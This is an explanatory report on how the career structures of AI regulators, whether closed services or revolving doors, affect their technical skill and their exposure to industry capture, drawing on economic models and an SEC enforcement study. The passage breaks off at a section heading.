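# How Regulators' Careers Affect Technical Skill and Capture in AI Oversight

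## What do closed careers, revolving doors, competence and capture mean?

Public bodies in several countries now test, monitor or regulate the most capable AI models. They include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. CAISSI was previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, before that, the US AI Safety Institute. All three bodies deal with frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines as general-purpose models so capable that they could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train these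 models.

Judging a frontier model takes people who know how developers build it and how to find out what it can do. Developers want to hire the same people and can pay them far more than regulators can. Even the early proposals for supervising the industry came partly from inside it. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists two people from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind among its first six authors.

Other parts of government have a milder form of this problem. The OECD's *Special focus* (2021) on public recruitment reports a 2020 survey of 33 countries, in which 23 governments were trying to attract more data and IT specialists. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies.) Low pay is one obstacle. Slow hiring is another, because candidates with scarce skills drop out when a competitor makes an offer sooner.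 A government can respond by training its own experts and keeping them for life, or by bringing in experts from industry for as long as they will stay.

### Two ways to staff a public body

In a closed career service, officials enter at junior level, usually soon after university and often through a competitive examination. They rise by internal promotion and have secure tenure. Their pay follows grade and length of service, and most expect to stay until they retire. In a porous system, people join at any level to fill a particular post, often straight from the industry the regulator oversees. They are not promised promotion and may be on fixed-term contracts. Their pay can move toward the market rate for their skill, and many go back to industry.

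These two types build on the OECD's (2019) distinction between career-based and position-based civil services. A career-based service selects people early in their careers and reserves most posts for existing civil servants. A position-based service lets candidates apply for a specific job, usually in competition with outsiders. The OECD credits the career-based model with building a dedicated and experienced staff, and the position-based model with flexibility and a wider mix of skills. These categories cover how officials are recruited, but not where they go when they leave.

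No country's civil service is purely closed or purely open. *The Public Service of 2025* (Bourgon, 2008) uses OECD surveys to place France, Japan, Korea and Spain among the countries that stress an entry examination, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Sweden among those that stress competition for posts. But Canada runs a career track for its economists and senior managers inside a job-based system. Korea has opened a fifth of its senior central-government posts to competition since 1998, and outsiders who win them get fixed-term contracts. Sweden abolished nearly all lifelong appointments but still employs more than 95 per cent of its government staff on permanent contracts, under the same employment law as other workers. Open entry and insecure tenure are therefore separate choices, and a claim that "closed" services do better or worse has to specify which of the five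 features explains the difference.

The type of civil service also does not determine whether it can find specialists. According to the OECD, 23 of 35 member countries had trouble attracting professionals to government, including Korea and New Zealand, which are at opposite ends of Bourgon's classification.

### The entry door and the exit door

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the companies it regulates. It helps to separate the entry door, through which industry staff join the regulator, from the exit door, through which officials leave for industry, because a government can allow one kind of move and block the other.

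Japan is the standard example of a civil service that is largely closed at entry and open at exit. Its officials join by examination, and many later move to companies, a practice known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Brezis and Cariolle, in *Financial Sector Regulation and the Revolving Door in US Commercial Banks*, group it with the French equivalent, *pantouflage*. In the United States, senior posts are open at both entry and exit. Duchin and Wang (2024) traced the careers of senior federal regulators from college onward and found that those who crossed between the public and private sectors typically did so several times. The OECD finds that movement to and from private firms tends to be limited where public servants stay for most of their careers.

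| | Exit door closed | Exit door open |
|---|---|---|
| **Entry door closed** | Officials join young and stay until retirement | Officials join young and later move to companies, as in Japan and France |
| **Entry door open** | Specialists join from industry in mid-career, but a long ban keeps them from going back | People move in both directions, as senior US regulators do |

The lower left cell describes the least familiar kind of regulator. It would get current industry skill without offering its staff a quick return to industry, and it would have to find experts willing to accept those terms.

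### Capture, and how to show it

Capture is the steady bending of regulation toward the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add a condition: the industry must bring the bending about through its own intent and action. They ask anyone who alleges capture to supply

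- a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Motive alone does not meet this test, and neither does the fact that a rule profits some companies, because every regulation redistributes income and so creates winners. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that such a body would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter is evidence only that one interested observer expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as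 evidence that they did. Carpenter and Moss regard the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct US airline regulator, as probably the closest to a proven case of capture, but even that case falls short on industry intent and action.

The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* explains that capture is hard to identify partly because outsiders can observe lobbying but not influence. They have to estimate what the regulator would have done had nobody lobbied it. The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests defining it by statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This works well for an agency with a clear legal mandate but poorly for a new testing body without one.

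Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard may leave real cases of capture undiagnosed. They think overdiagnosis is the more common error, and that seems right for scholars judging an existing agency. But someone designing a new agency can sensibly guard against a risk that nobody has yet proved.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or completely replaced. Carpenter and Moss suspect that there is some weak capture nearly everywhere.

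Capture can also differ in whether it adds rules or weakens them. Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out. Dickinson (2026), who is sceptical of new AI law in general, applies that worry to AI in *Law Proofing the Future* and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Carpenter and Moss describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. An AI evaluator whose tests grew easier each year under pressure from developers would be an example.

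### Jobs, outlook and information

Economists often model capture as a problem in a chain from legislature to regulator to company, as Dal Bó (2006) does in a review of the theory and evidence. The company knows things about itself that the regulator can only partly discover, and the legislature learns little beyond what the regulator reports. The company can therefore benefit if the regulator stays silent about what it finds, which in the case of AI might be a bad result on a safety test.

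The company can reward an official's silence with a job. An official who hopes for one goes easy on likely employers, and the two sides don't need to make a deal because both can see how the industry has treated lenient officials before. Brezis and Cariolle call what such an official can sell "bureaucratic capital": contacts, influence and inside knowledge of the rules. In their model, the official puts effort into building this capital while in office. After leaving, she earns a premium on top of her ordinary salary for as long as she works in the industry, equal to the amount of capital times its market price. The capital can consist of honest expertise or of needless complexity that she wrote into the rules herself, so a former regulator's high salary does not show which of these the company is buying.

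In cultural capture, regulators come to share an industry's views without any exchange of favours. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. In one of its anecdotes, staff setting up a new US consumer-finance bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010. An executive mistook an employee of the agency that supervised banks for one of the bureau's visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

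Much of Kwak's evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers named some participants "stars", supposedly for their score on a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. That is very different from a decision about a bank or an AI model, and Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that culture decided a regulatory outcome. The regulator may sincerely believe the industry's argument, which may be reasonable. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard as any other kind, so a shared outlook that no company set out to create would not count, though it could still sway an evaluator. Regulators' outlook also doesn't always favour industry. Kwak contrasts bank supervisors with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits tend to arrive already wanting to protect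 the environment.

Information dependence means that a regulator relies on a company for the facts, access or tools it needs to judge that company. Kwak cites two legal scholars on how this arises. Nicholas Bagley observes that an agency acting in good faith may lack the means to review a company's information sceptically. Wendy Wagner describes companies that bury an agency in complex submissions, all of which it must consider by law. Dickinson considers the danger acute in AI, where knowledge is scattered and changes quickly, and agencies short of expertise turn to the industry's specialists.

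Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A ban on later industry jobs removes the hope of a reward, but it doesn't change the outlook a recruit brings from a developer or an agency's need to ask that developer for data.

### Independence from politicians

A public body can also lose its independence to the government of the day. A minister seeking an AI company's investment may want an awkward finding softened or delayed. The OECD treats merit-based hiring as a counterweight to politicians, who may put popularity or private profit ahead of the public good. Secure tenure adds protection because a minister cannot easily dismiss an official who brings bad news.

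As governments moved staff onto ordinary contracts, Bourgon asked whether this would expose those staff to more political pressure. Australia had already abolished performance pay for its department heads because it feared "excessive responsiveness" to ministers. By contrast, the United States goes furthest in giving senior posts to political appointees. The OECD's *The Senior Management in the Public Service of Central Governments* (2008) counted roughly as many political appointees as career officials in those posts.

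An official can be independent of politicians without being independent of industry. Tenure protects her from ministers whether she is strict or lenient with industry, and an expert hired from an AI developer may owe nothing to any politician.

### Two kinds of competence

"Technical skill" covers only part of what an AI oversight body has to know. Frontier skill is the ability to understand, run and test the newest models, and it goes out of date quickly. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, but no evaluator could apply that judgement to the models of 2026. People keep frontier skill by working with new models, most of which are inside the companies.

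Institutional knowledge is knowledge of law, procedure and past cases, including what a developer promised, which objections it raised and which decisions held up in court. Staff build this knowledge over their tenure, and the regulator loses it when they leave. The OECD's *Managing an Ageing Public Service Through Tailored Policies for Older Workers* (2025) lists the loss of critical knowledge among the main challenges of an ageing public workforce. A body with high turnover would face the same loss much earlier.

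A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. The safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed give a fair outline of this work and of the decisions around it, and the tasks call for different people:

- **Testing for dangerous capabilities.** This takes specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, working with engineers who can draw out the most a model is able to do. A clumsy test makes a dangerous model look safe.
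- **Testing controllability.** Evaluators check whether the model behaves predictably and stays within its limits, which demands research-level knowledge of how developers train models and how training goes wrong.
- **Scrutinising the developer's own risk assessment.** Here the evaluator needs enough frontier skill to spot a weak experiment, and an auditor's habit of asking what the company left out.
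- **Deciding on release.** The options run from free release through release with safeguards to no release. Whoever decides, or advises on the decision, needs law, procedure and a record of how the body treated earlier models.
- **Monitoring after release.** New information or new ways of enhancing a model can change its risk, so someone has to keep the file, notice the change and order fresh tests.

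For most of these tasks, the evaluator needs access to the model before its release and to records of how the developer trained and tested it, and the developer controls both. Anderljung and colleagues proposed disclosure rules, monitoring and whistleblower protection so that regulators could see how models are developed. Without some power of this kind, even a body with excellent staff could judge only what the developer chose to show it.

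## How could a career structure change what regulators know and decide?

Even if a public evaluator gets the access it needs, what its staff look for in a model and what they report may depend on where they expect to be working in three years. Whether they can find anything depends on how and when they learned their skills. Economists and political scientists have theories about how careers affect both skill and decisions, mostly developed with banks, utilities and securities law in mind. The theories about decisions disagree even about whether the prospect of an industry job makes officials softer or tougher.

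### What an official might be selling

Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, officials go easy on companies in the hope of a job. Brezis and Weiss (1997) treat the job as an implicit bribe. Where open bribes are too dangerous, a company can offer former regulators a higher wage than they could get elsewhere, and will do so as long as lax regulation is worth more to it than the wage costs. They also argue that an official's salary in office can't change her decisions, because she receives it whatever she decides. By this argument, better public pay alone would not keep regulators strict, but that holds only if the official is going to leave anyway. An official who could stay for life compares the industry job with the salary she would give up.

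deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2014), who studied trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set this against the human-capital hypothesis. Here employers pay for proven skill, and an official proves hers by taking on hard cases and doing them well, so the prospect of an industry job makes her stricter. Much depends on who the employer is. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how the SEC builds a case, and an aggressive SEC brings it clients. A company under investigation gains nothing from its examiner's toughness. An AI evaluator's next employer may well be a frontier developer, which needs people who can test models and also has models of its own awaiting her verdict. It has a use for her skill and for her silence.

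The careers of bank supervisors fitted a trade of favours badly, so Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, suggested a different explanation, regulatory schooling. On this view, people take regulatory jobs to learn complex rules and how the agency applies them, then later sell that knowledge. How an official treats any one company hardly matters. Her knowledge should be worth most when the rules are complicated and the agency enforces them hard, so regulatory schooling implies that people leave for industry more often in strict periods. Rent-seeking, the trade of favours, implies that they leave less often in those periods, because officials have done few favours and should get few offers.

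If companies pay former officials for their knowledge of the rules, officials also gain by making the rules harder to know. Zheng, in *The revolving door*, calls this a market-expansion incentive. Officials who plan to advise companies later have a reason to bring more cases, seek higher penalties and prefer flexible standards to bright-line rules, because all of these make companies need more advice. Zheng presents this as a neglected possibility and doesn't argue that it dominates. Brezis and Cariolle (2017), in *The Revolving Door*, describe a similar incentive to build up what they call bureaucratic capital. In their model, an official builds up more of it the higher the price companies pay, the longer she serves and the longer she expects to work in industry. Long service is therefore no protection by itself, and a Japanese-style career, with decades in government and then a company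 post, would give an official the most time to build up this capital.

Officials can also be lenient without having a future job in mind. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models public-spirited officials who want to avoid criticism, so they make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes hidden. A company complains about a harsh decision but not about a generous one, so an official worried about criticism is generous more often than the facts warrant. Anyone who saw only the official's decisions might mistake this for capture. An AI evaluator is in much the same position when a developer is ready to dispute a bad result in public.

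### What the pay gap is worth

An invented example shows how strong the incentive could be. An official earns $180,000 a year and could earn $600,000 in industry. Some conduct of hers raises the yearly chance of an offer from 10% to 20%. Her expected gain is the extra chance multiplied by the pay gap:

(0.20 − 0.10) × ($600,000 − $180,000) = $42,000

This counts one year of the higher salary. Counting five years would bring the gain to $210,000, more than she earns in a year.

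She gains $42,000 from whichever conduct developers look for when hiring, whether that is overlooking things or finding what other testers missed. The size of the pay gap determines how strong the incentive is, and what employers reward determines whether it favors leniency or skill. If the industry salary rose to $1.02 million, the same ten percentage points would be worth $84,000, so a boom in AI pay strengthens whichever incentive already exists.

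Employers may well reward both leniency and rigour. If going easy raises a regulator's chance of an offer by ten percentage points and a reputation for rigour raises it by six, at the same salary, then leniency has a net advantage of four points, worth $16,800. A modest risk of being caught, or ordinary pride in her work, could outweigh that.

An official on a term appointment has to leave when it ends, so a developer's offer should be compared with what she could earn elsewhere afterward, not with her present salary. If several companies outside her remit would then pay her $550,000, a developer's offer of $600,000 improves her position by only $50,000, and raising her chance of getting that offer by ten percentage points is worth $5,000 to her. Scarce skills can therefore protect an official's independence, as long as some of the good jobs are at companies she doesn't examine.

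### When an open door might help

Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, showed that a government might want its officials to have prospects in industry. In Che's model, an official cannot control whether she gets a chance to move to industry, but she can affect how qualified she is, and how qualified she looks, if she does. Working on her industry qualifications can also make her a better regulator, and she may regulate more aggressively to show the company her ability.

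Che also finds that a government may do well to tolerate some collusion. An official can sell her silence only about something she has found, so the hope of a side deal gives her a reason to look. A government that prevented every deal might get less monitoring. This argument is hard to apply to AI safety testing because it holds only if the extra monitoring benefits the public more than the deals harm it. If an evaluator discovers that a model is dangerous and then hides the finding, the public has paid for the discovery without benefiting from it.

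*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant 1995) examines trust between public utilities and their regulators. A utility invests in a plant that will last for decades, and once the plant is built, the regulator can cut prices and leave the company unable to recover the cost. A company that expects this won't build. The paper models the relationship as a repeated game, in which each side's moves depend on what happened before. If managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together, neither side has future dealings to protect, and the incentive to invest is minimal. The company can do better with staggered terms and a revolving door, because people on both sides still have something to lose.

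*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that the same logic can lead to a much worse bargain, in which the promise of later jobs sustains collusion. The company and regulator come to rely on each other for silence, instead of for investment as in Salant's model, and nothing in the mathematics of repeated play makes the better outcome more likely. The collusion model seems closer to AI oversight, because developers already have plenty of reasons to invest and the public's main interest is in what the evaluator reports.

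Even so, De Chiara and Schwarz don't recommend banning officials from moving to industry. A ban would waste the know-how that former officials take with them, and the government would have to pay recruits more to make up for the loss of a lucrative second career. In an earlier version of the work, they found that allowing or blocking the move according to the official's report usually works better than a blanket ban. Under such a rule, an evaluator who had cleared a developer's model might be barred from joining that developer, while one who had found fault could join. This would give evaluators a small incentive to find fault.

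### Who becomes a regulator, and who stays

All of these models concern how an official behaves once she is in the job. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) models who takes the job. Workers have either high or low skill, and a skilled worker has the same advantage in banking as in regulation. Banks compete for staff, so bankers earn the full value of their expected output. Regulators get a benefit on top of their pay, such as a sense of public purpose, that everyone values equally. The regulatory agency tries to produce as many useful reports as it can on a fixed budget.

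In Bond and Glode's numerical example, a skilled worker produces a useful report two times in three and a less skilled one once in three. Banks pay them 200 and 100. Both would accept 50 less to work in regulation because of the sense of purpose it gives them, so the agency has to offer 150 and 50. A skilled worker therefore costs the agency three times as much as a less skilled one but produces only twice as much. On a budget of 600, the agency could hire four skilled workers and expect 2.7 useful reports, or twelve less skilled workers and expect four, so it hires the less skilled ones. The sense of purpose that attracts people to the agency thus also leads it to hire weaker staff. With a bigger budget, it would hire more of them and turn to skilled workers only when no less skilled ones were left.

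A banking boom makes things worse. If the payoff from banking doubles, the less skilled worker can earn 200 at a bank and costs the agency 150. The budget of 600 now hires four people, and expected reports fall from four to 1.3. If an agency had skilled staff, they leave first. Bond and Glode find that bankers then misbehave more, because fewer and less skilled regulators are watching more of them.

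They also work out a version with two career stages. Young people join the regulator because the work improves their chance of becoming highly skilled. Those who succeed move to banks in mid-career, and the rest stay because moving would cost them more than they would gain. Such an agency trains people for industry and keeps those who learnt least. But blocking these moves would make the job less attractive to young recruits, so the agency would have to pay them more to join. US data give some sign of such a drawback. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners*, found that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws had less expertise and served shorter terms than those in other states.

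How much of this applies to AI depends on whether weaker staff can substitute for stronger ones, a condition Bond and Glode acknowledge their result requires. Twelve ordinary examiners can probably read more loan files than four brilliant ones, but it is much less likely that twelve ordinary engineers could draw out a hidden capability that takes an expert to find. If they can't, the agency has to pay for experts or do without the test. The regulators in this model also never go easy on anyone, so the model applies to skill but not to leniency.

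Bond and Glode also suggest why people might move from industry into regulation. Someone who has grown rich in industry has less need for a higher salary and may choose to finish her career in public service. An AI oversight body could recruit such people from developers, though they may still own the shares that made them rich.

### Why officials bother to become experts

Bond and Glode assume that young regulators gain skill just by doing the job. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, assume instead that expertise takes effort to acquire and that much of it is worth little outside the agency. Knowing how the agency keeps its records, or what a company promised it two years ago, does little to raise an official's salary elsewhere. Learning such things benefits her only if the government keeps her and lets her use them, so if she doubts that it will, she is better off not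 learning them.

In their model, a legislature deals with an official over two periods. The official is either a "zealot", who cares about policy as well as pay, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay. She knows her type, but the legislature does not. The outcome in each period is the policy she chooses plus a random shock, which only an expert can see before choosing. The legislature cannot pay her for becoming an expert, but it can grant her discretion, meaning a wider range of policies to choose from. In the second period, it can grant more discretion to an official who has acquired expertise. Jobs outside government pay more.

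Slackers never invest in this setting, and they leave after the first period, because extra discretion is worth nothing to someone who doesn't care what the policy is. A zealot who has become an expert will choose to stay if

A − B > (w − g) + zc

Here A is the value she places on second-period policy when she makes it herself with an expert's discretion, and B is its value to her when an uninformed official makes it with a newcomer's discretion. Outside pay is w, government pay is g, the cost of becoming an expert is c, and z is the share of zealots among new recruits. Her influence over policy has to be worth more to her than the salary she gives up plus an allowance for the chance that her replacement would also become an expert.

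Tenure matters because a regulator must acquire expertise before she can benefit from it. The more certain she is of being able to stay, the more she will sacrifice to learn. But she has nothing to stay for if she has no discretion, and without tenure she may lose that discretion before she has used it. Gailmard and Patty conclude that tenure and discretion are each necessary to solve this problem and together sufficient. Even so, no expertise develops if government pay is too far below outside pay, if expertise is too hard to acquire, or if the agency's policy views are too far from the legislature's. The solution also fails if almost every recruit is a zealot, because each can leave the learning to the next.

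The experts who remain have strong views about policy. Gailmard and Patty call this "politicized competence", and their model never produces neutral experts. An AI agency that worked this way might resist pressure from developers and still not be impartial, because the staff who stayed would be those who cared most about AI policy, whichever side they favored.

Gailmard and Patty limit their argument to expertise that loses at least part of its value when the official leaves, because the labour market already gives people a reason to acquire portable skills without tenure. Their model therefore fits institutional knowledge well but is a poor fit for frontier AI skills. They assume that outside pay doesn't rise steeply enough with expertise to make slackers invest in it too. For people who test frontier models, it very probably rises that steeply, so slackers would learn the skill and leave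 with it. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) find that the pay and promotion policies that sort slackers from zealots are quite different in agencies whose expertise has value in the private sector. A single personnel system might therefore work for an AI body's lawyers but not for its engineers.

An AI body would also have to offer officials something in place of money. With the salaries in the earlier example, w − g is $420,000 a year, and an official's influence over policy would have to be worth at least that much to her. A body that can block a release might offer enough influence for some people. That would be much harder for a body that only advises, or that tests models only when developers agree.

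### How quickly skill goes stale

Tenure keeps people in place, but frontier skill ages while they are there. A simple model, with invented numbers, gives an idea of the size of the problem. Let S be the average frontier skill of the staff, where 1 is fully current and 0 is useless. Each year a share q of the staff leaves and fully skilled entrants replace them, which closes a fraction q of the gap between S and 1. Skill also decays at rate d. The yearly change in average skill is therefore

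q(1 − S) − dS

and S settles where this equals zero, at q/(q + d).

If d = 0.5, half of a person's frontier skill goes out of date each year. Skill in a closed service that replaces 5% of its staff a year, with an average stay of twenty years, then settles at 0.09. In a porous service that replaces a third of its staff a year, with an average stay of three years, it settles at 0.40. If only 5% of skill went out of date each year, the same two services would settle at 0.50 and 0.87. A closed service can thus keep a moderate level of skill in a slow-moving field but very little in a fast-moving one, even if it treats its staff the same way.

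If retraining restores a share r of the staff to full skill each year, the formula becomes (q + r)/(q + r + d). With r = 0.5, the closed service settles at 0.52, above the porous service's 0.40 without retraining. To match 0.40, it would need r = 0.28, which means bringing a little over a quarter of the staff fully up to date every year. Courses probably could not do this. Retraining might have to consist of long periods of real testing or secondments to developers, and secondments would partly restore the movement between regulator and industry that the closed service had ended.

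The formula leaves out institutional knowledge, which behaves in the opposite way because new staff arrive with none. If staff learn a quarter of what they still don't know each year, the average settles at 0.25/(0.25 + q) by the same reasoning.

| | Frontier skill | Institutional knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service, no retraining (q = 0.05) | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Closed service, half the staff retrained yearly (q = 0.05, r = 0.5) | 0.52 | 0.83 |
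| Porous system, no retraining (q = 0.33) | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The retrained closed service comes out ahead on both counts, but only because the model charges nothing for retraining and assumes that it works.

Entrants may not be fully skilled, and Bond and Glode give a reason to expect they won't be. If they arrived with 60% of full skill, the porous system's 0.40 would fall to 0.24. The formula also treats leavers as average, but the best people may leave first. Average skill can mislead too, since a team may manage with two people at the frontier if the others know how to use their expertise.

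The more serious omission is loyalty. An entrant straight from a developer counts as a full 1 even if she shares its view of which risks matter, has close friends there or plans to return. If a third of the staff is new each year and people leave at random, about 55% will have joined within the past two years. In the closed service the figure is about 10%, and most of those would have come from university. High turnover therefore brings in both current skill and recent ties to the industry.

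### Telling the hypotheses apart

A strict official who later takes a good industry job fits the human-capital hypothesis, but also regulatory schooling and Zheng's market expansion. A lenient official who later joins the company she examined fits rent-seeking, but she may only have wanted to avoid criticism, or have agreed with the company. Comparing the same official's decisions across companies and over time is more informative. Rent-seeking implies that she treats likely employers more leniently than other companies, and increasingly so as her departure approaches. Fear of criticism alone would not explain that pattern.

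The same regulator can also face different incentives in different parts of her work. The human-capital incentive applies only to work that employers can see. An evaluator who wants to impress a developer will run a novel test on the newest model rather than do the dull work of monitoring an old one, so she could look rigorous while neglecting that part of her job.

| Hypothesis | Strictness in office | When officials leave | Whom industry hires | If the exit door closes |
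|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent-seeking | Lower, especially toward likely employers and close to departure | After favourable decisions, and less often when enforcement is strict | Officials with a lenient record | Decisions become stricter |
| Human-capital | Higher in work that employers can see | After demanding cases, with the most skilled going first | Officials with proven skill | Effort falls and skilled recruits cost more |
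| Regulatory schooling | Little effect on how an official treats any one company | Once they know the rules, and more often when rules are complex and enforcement is strict | Officials who understand the rules and the agency's methods | Fewer people join in order to learn |
| Market expansion | Higher, with more cases and more complicated rules | Once companies need more help with the rules | Officials who can guide companies through the rules they helped to write | Officials have less reason to add complexity |

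## Does the revolving door weaken enforcement at the SEC?

Many lawyers at the SEC, which polices US securities markets, leave for the private firms that defend companies against the agency, where they can earn far more. Lawyers heading for those firms would be lenient in their SEC cases under the rent-seeking hypothesis and tough under the human-capital hypothesis. deHaan and colleagues tested the two hypotheses by comparing the results SEC lawyers got in court with the jobs they took afterwards.

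### What happened in 284 accounting cases

The sample began as 865 enforcement actions over false company accounts. Excluding cases from before 1990, cases that never went to court and cases with missing records left 284 civil cases, filed between 1990 and 2007. The court dockets named 336 SEC lawyers. Most cases had more than one lawyer, so the analysis uses 666 pairings of a lawyer with a case.

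Research assistants traced the lawyers through legal directories, LinkedIn and disclosure letters that the SEC released on request. By July 2011, 196 of them still worked at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere. Each lawyer's score was the number of cases in the sample in which his new firm had defended someone against the SEC. For example, one lawyer scored 6 because he joined Latham & Watkins, which had defended six of the cases. Lawyers who stayed, or who joined a firm that had defended none of the cases, scored 0. The idea is that a firm that often faces the SEC has the most use for a former SEC lawyer, whether for his skill or his contacts.

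deHaan and colleagues measured the SEC's toughness by how much money it collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether it charged the chief executive personally. They did not count wins and losses because 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement can mean that the SEC all but dropped the charges or that the defendant accepted everything the SEC asked for.

SEC lawyers who left for law firms of any kind differed little from the rest. They collected more in cases where the SEC collected anything, but were no more likely to charge a chief executive or to have a criminal case brought alongside their own. Lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC differed more clearly, having been tougher on all three measures. This difference remained after adjusting for the company's size and finances, the severity of the fraud, press coverage, and the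 lawyer's education and experience.

| Measure of toughness | Across the sample | One step up in the new firm's score | Possible sign of rent-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money collected | Median $84,000, mean $5.8 million | 28% more, where the SEC collected anything | Less when the defence firms employed many former SEC lawyers |
| Criminal proceedings | 45% of pairings | 6.8% more likely | No link to the score for lawyers in Washington |
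| Chief executive charged | 54% of pairings | 7.4% more likely | Less often in a lawyer's last year |

One step here means moving from a firm that had defended one case in the sample to a firm that had defended two. The 28% is probably too high for that step. The regression uses the logarithm of the score, and going from one to two raises the logarithm by less than one unit, so the reported coefficient implies between 12% and 21%. The result for chief executives is also statistically weak. If there were no real link, chance would produce one at least that strong about 6% of the time.

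The last column comes from a search for rent-seeking in the situations where deHaan and colleagues thought the temptation would be greatest. Lawyers in the Washington office work close to the senior officials they might one day lobby. Among these lawyers, there was no longer a link between joining a specialist firm and criminal proceedings. Those who joined such firms therefore lacked the extra toughness seen elsewhere, but they were not clearly softer than their colleagues. The finding on former SEC lawyers concerns what they can achieve for clients after they leave, and it doesn't show that they were lenient in office.

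The drop in charges against chief executives in a lawyer's last year at the SEC looks more like a favour to future employers. But a lawyer who had already secured a job might ease off because another success would no longer help him. The best test would compare the same lawyer's last cases with his earlier ones. Only 15 of the lawyers who joined law firms had cases in both periods, and their results showed no clear change. No lawyer in the sample joined a firm he had faced in one of these cases.

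deHaan and colleagues also looked at the entry door. They found earlier careers for 195 of the pairings, and in 141 of these the lawyer had come to the SEC from a law firm. Those lawyers were neither softer nor tougher than the others.

### What the court records leave out

Specialist firms may hire the best lawyers, who would have got tough results anyway. deHaan and colleagues tried to rule this out by estimating how likely each lawyer was to leave, and the main results held. They also argue that the distinction matters little for policy, since the SEC got the tough results either way. But it does matter for predicting what would happen if SEC lawyers could no longer move to these firms. If the prospect of a job makes lawyers work harder, they would work less hard without it. If firms pick the most talented, those lawyers might work as hard as before, but fewer of them might join the SEC.

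The study also uses the job a lawyer eventually took as a stand-in for the job he hoped for. But lawyers who stayed at the SEC may have been just as tempted as those who left to go easy on defendants in the hope of a job offer. If the offer never came, they would be in the comparison group.

The outcome measures also have gaps. In the trucking case, the SEC asked for no penalties from the defendants who settled, but this was because they couldn't pay, not because the SEC was lenient. The dockets also don't show who made the decisions. The lawyer who joined Latham & Watkins had risen to associate director of enforcement by the time he left, but the study has no detailed data on seniority and counts him the same as a junior colleague.

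The largest gap in the study is what happened before a case reached court. The SEC's trial lawyers usually take over once the agency has decided to bring charges. By then, someone could already have done a company a favour by dropping the investigation or by settling early through an administrative proceeding. The study excludes these proceedings, which usually bring milder sanctions. The SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated but did not charge.

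deHaan and colleagues tried to get around this with cases that had drawn heavy press coverage, in which the SEC would have found it hard not to bring charges. If lawyers usually did favours by dropping cases, they would have had to do them later in these ones, by seeking lighter penalties. There was no sign of that. But a lawyer would also be taking the greatest risk by doing a favour in a case that reporters were following.

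In *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, published alongside the study's final version, Hayes (2015) examined how the study measures career incentives and regulatory oversight. She called it "interesting and creative" but judged its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, had made a similar complaint in *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) about an academic study, apparently an earlier draft of this one. POGO said the academics had looked at "only a sliver of the SEC's work" and left out its rule-making, the exemptions it grants to particular companies and its decisions to drop investigations.

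Hayes's verdict seems too harsh on the narrow question of whether lawyers bound for specialist defence firms routinely went easy in court. If they had, these results would be hard to explain. But she and POGO are right that the study can't answer the broader question of whether the revolving door weakens the SEC.

Later research gives some reason to worry about the stages of enforcement that deHaan and colleagues missed. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, used payroll data on 23 million federal employees. Limits on later jobs apply once an employee's base salary passes a threshold, and the paper found an unusual number of people paid just below it, as if they were protecting their chances of leaving. According to a literature review by Duchin and Wang, the same researchers also found that SEC lawyers file more enforcement actions once stricter limits apply to them.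 A count of actions partly captures the decision to bring a case, which deHaan and colleagues could not observe. This result is compatible with theirs, since lawyers could bring fewer cases while they hoped for an industry job and still fight hard in the cases they brought.

### Who sets the agenda

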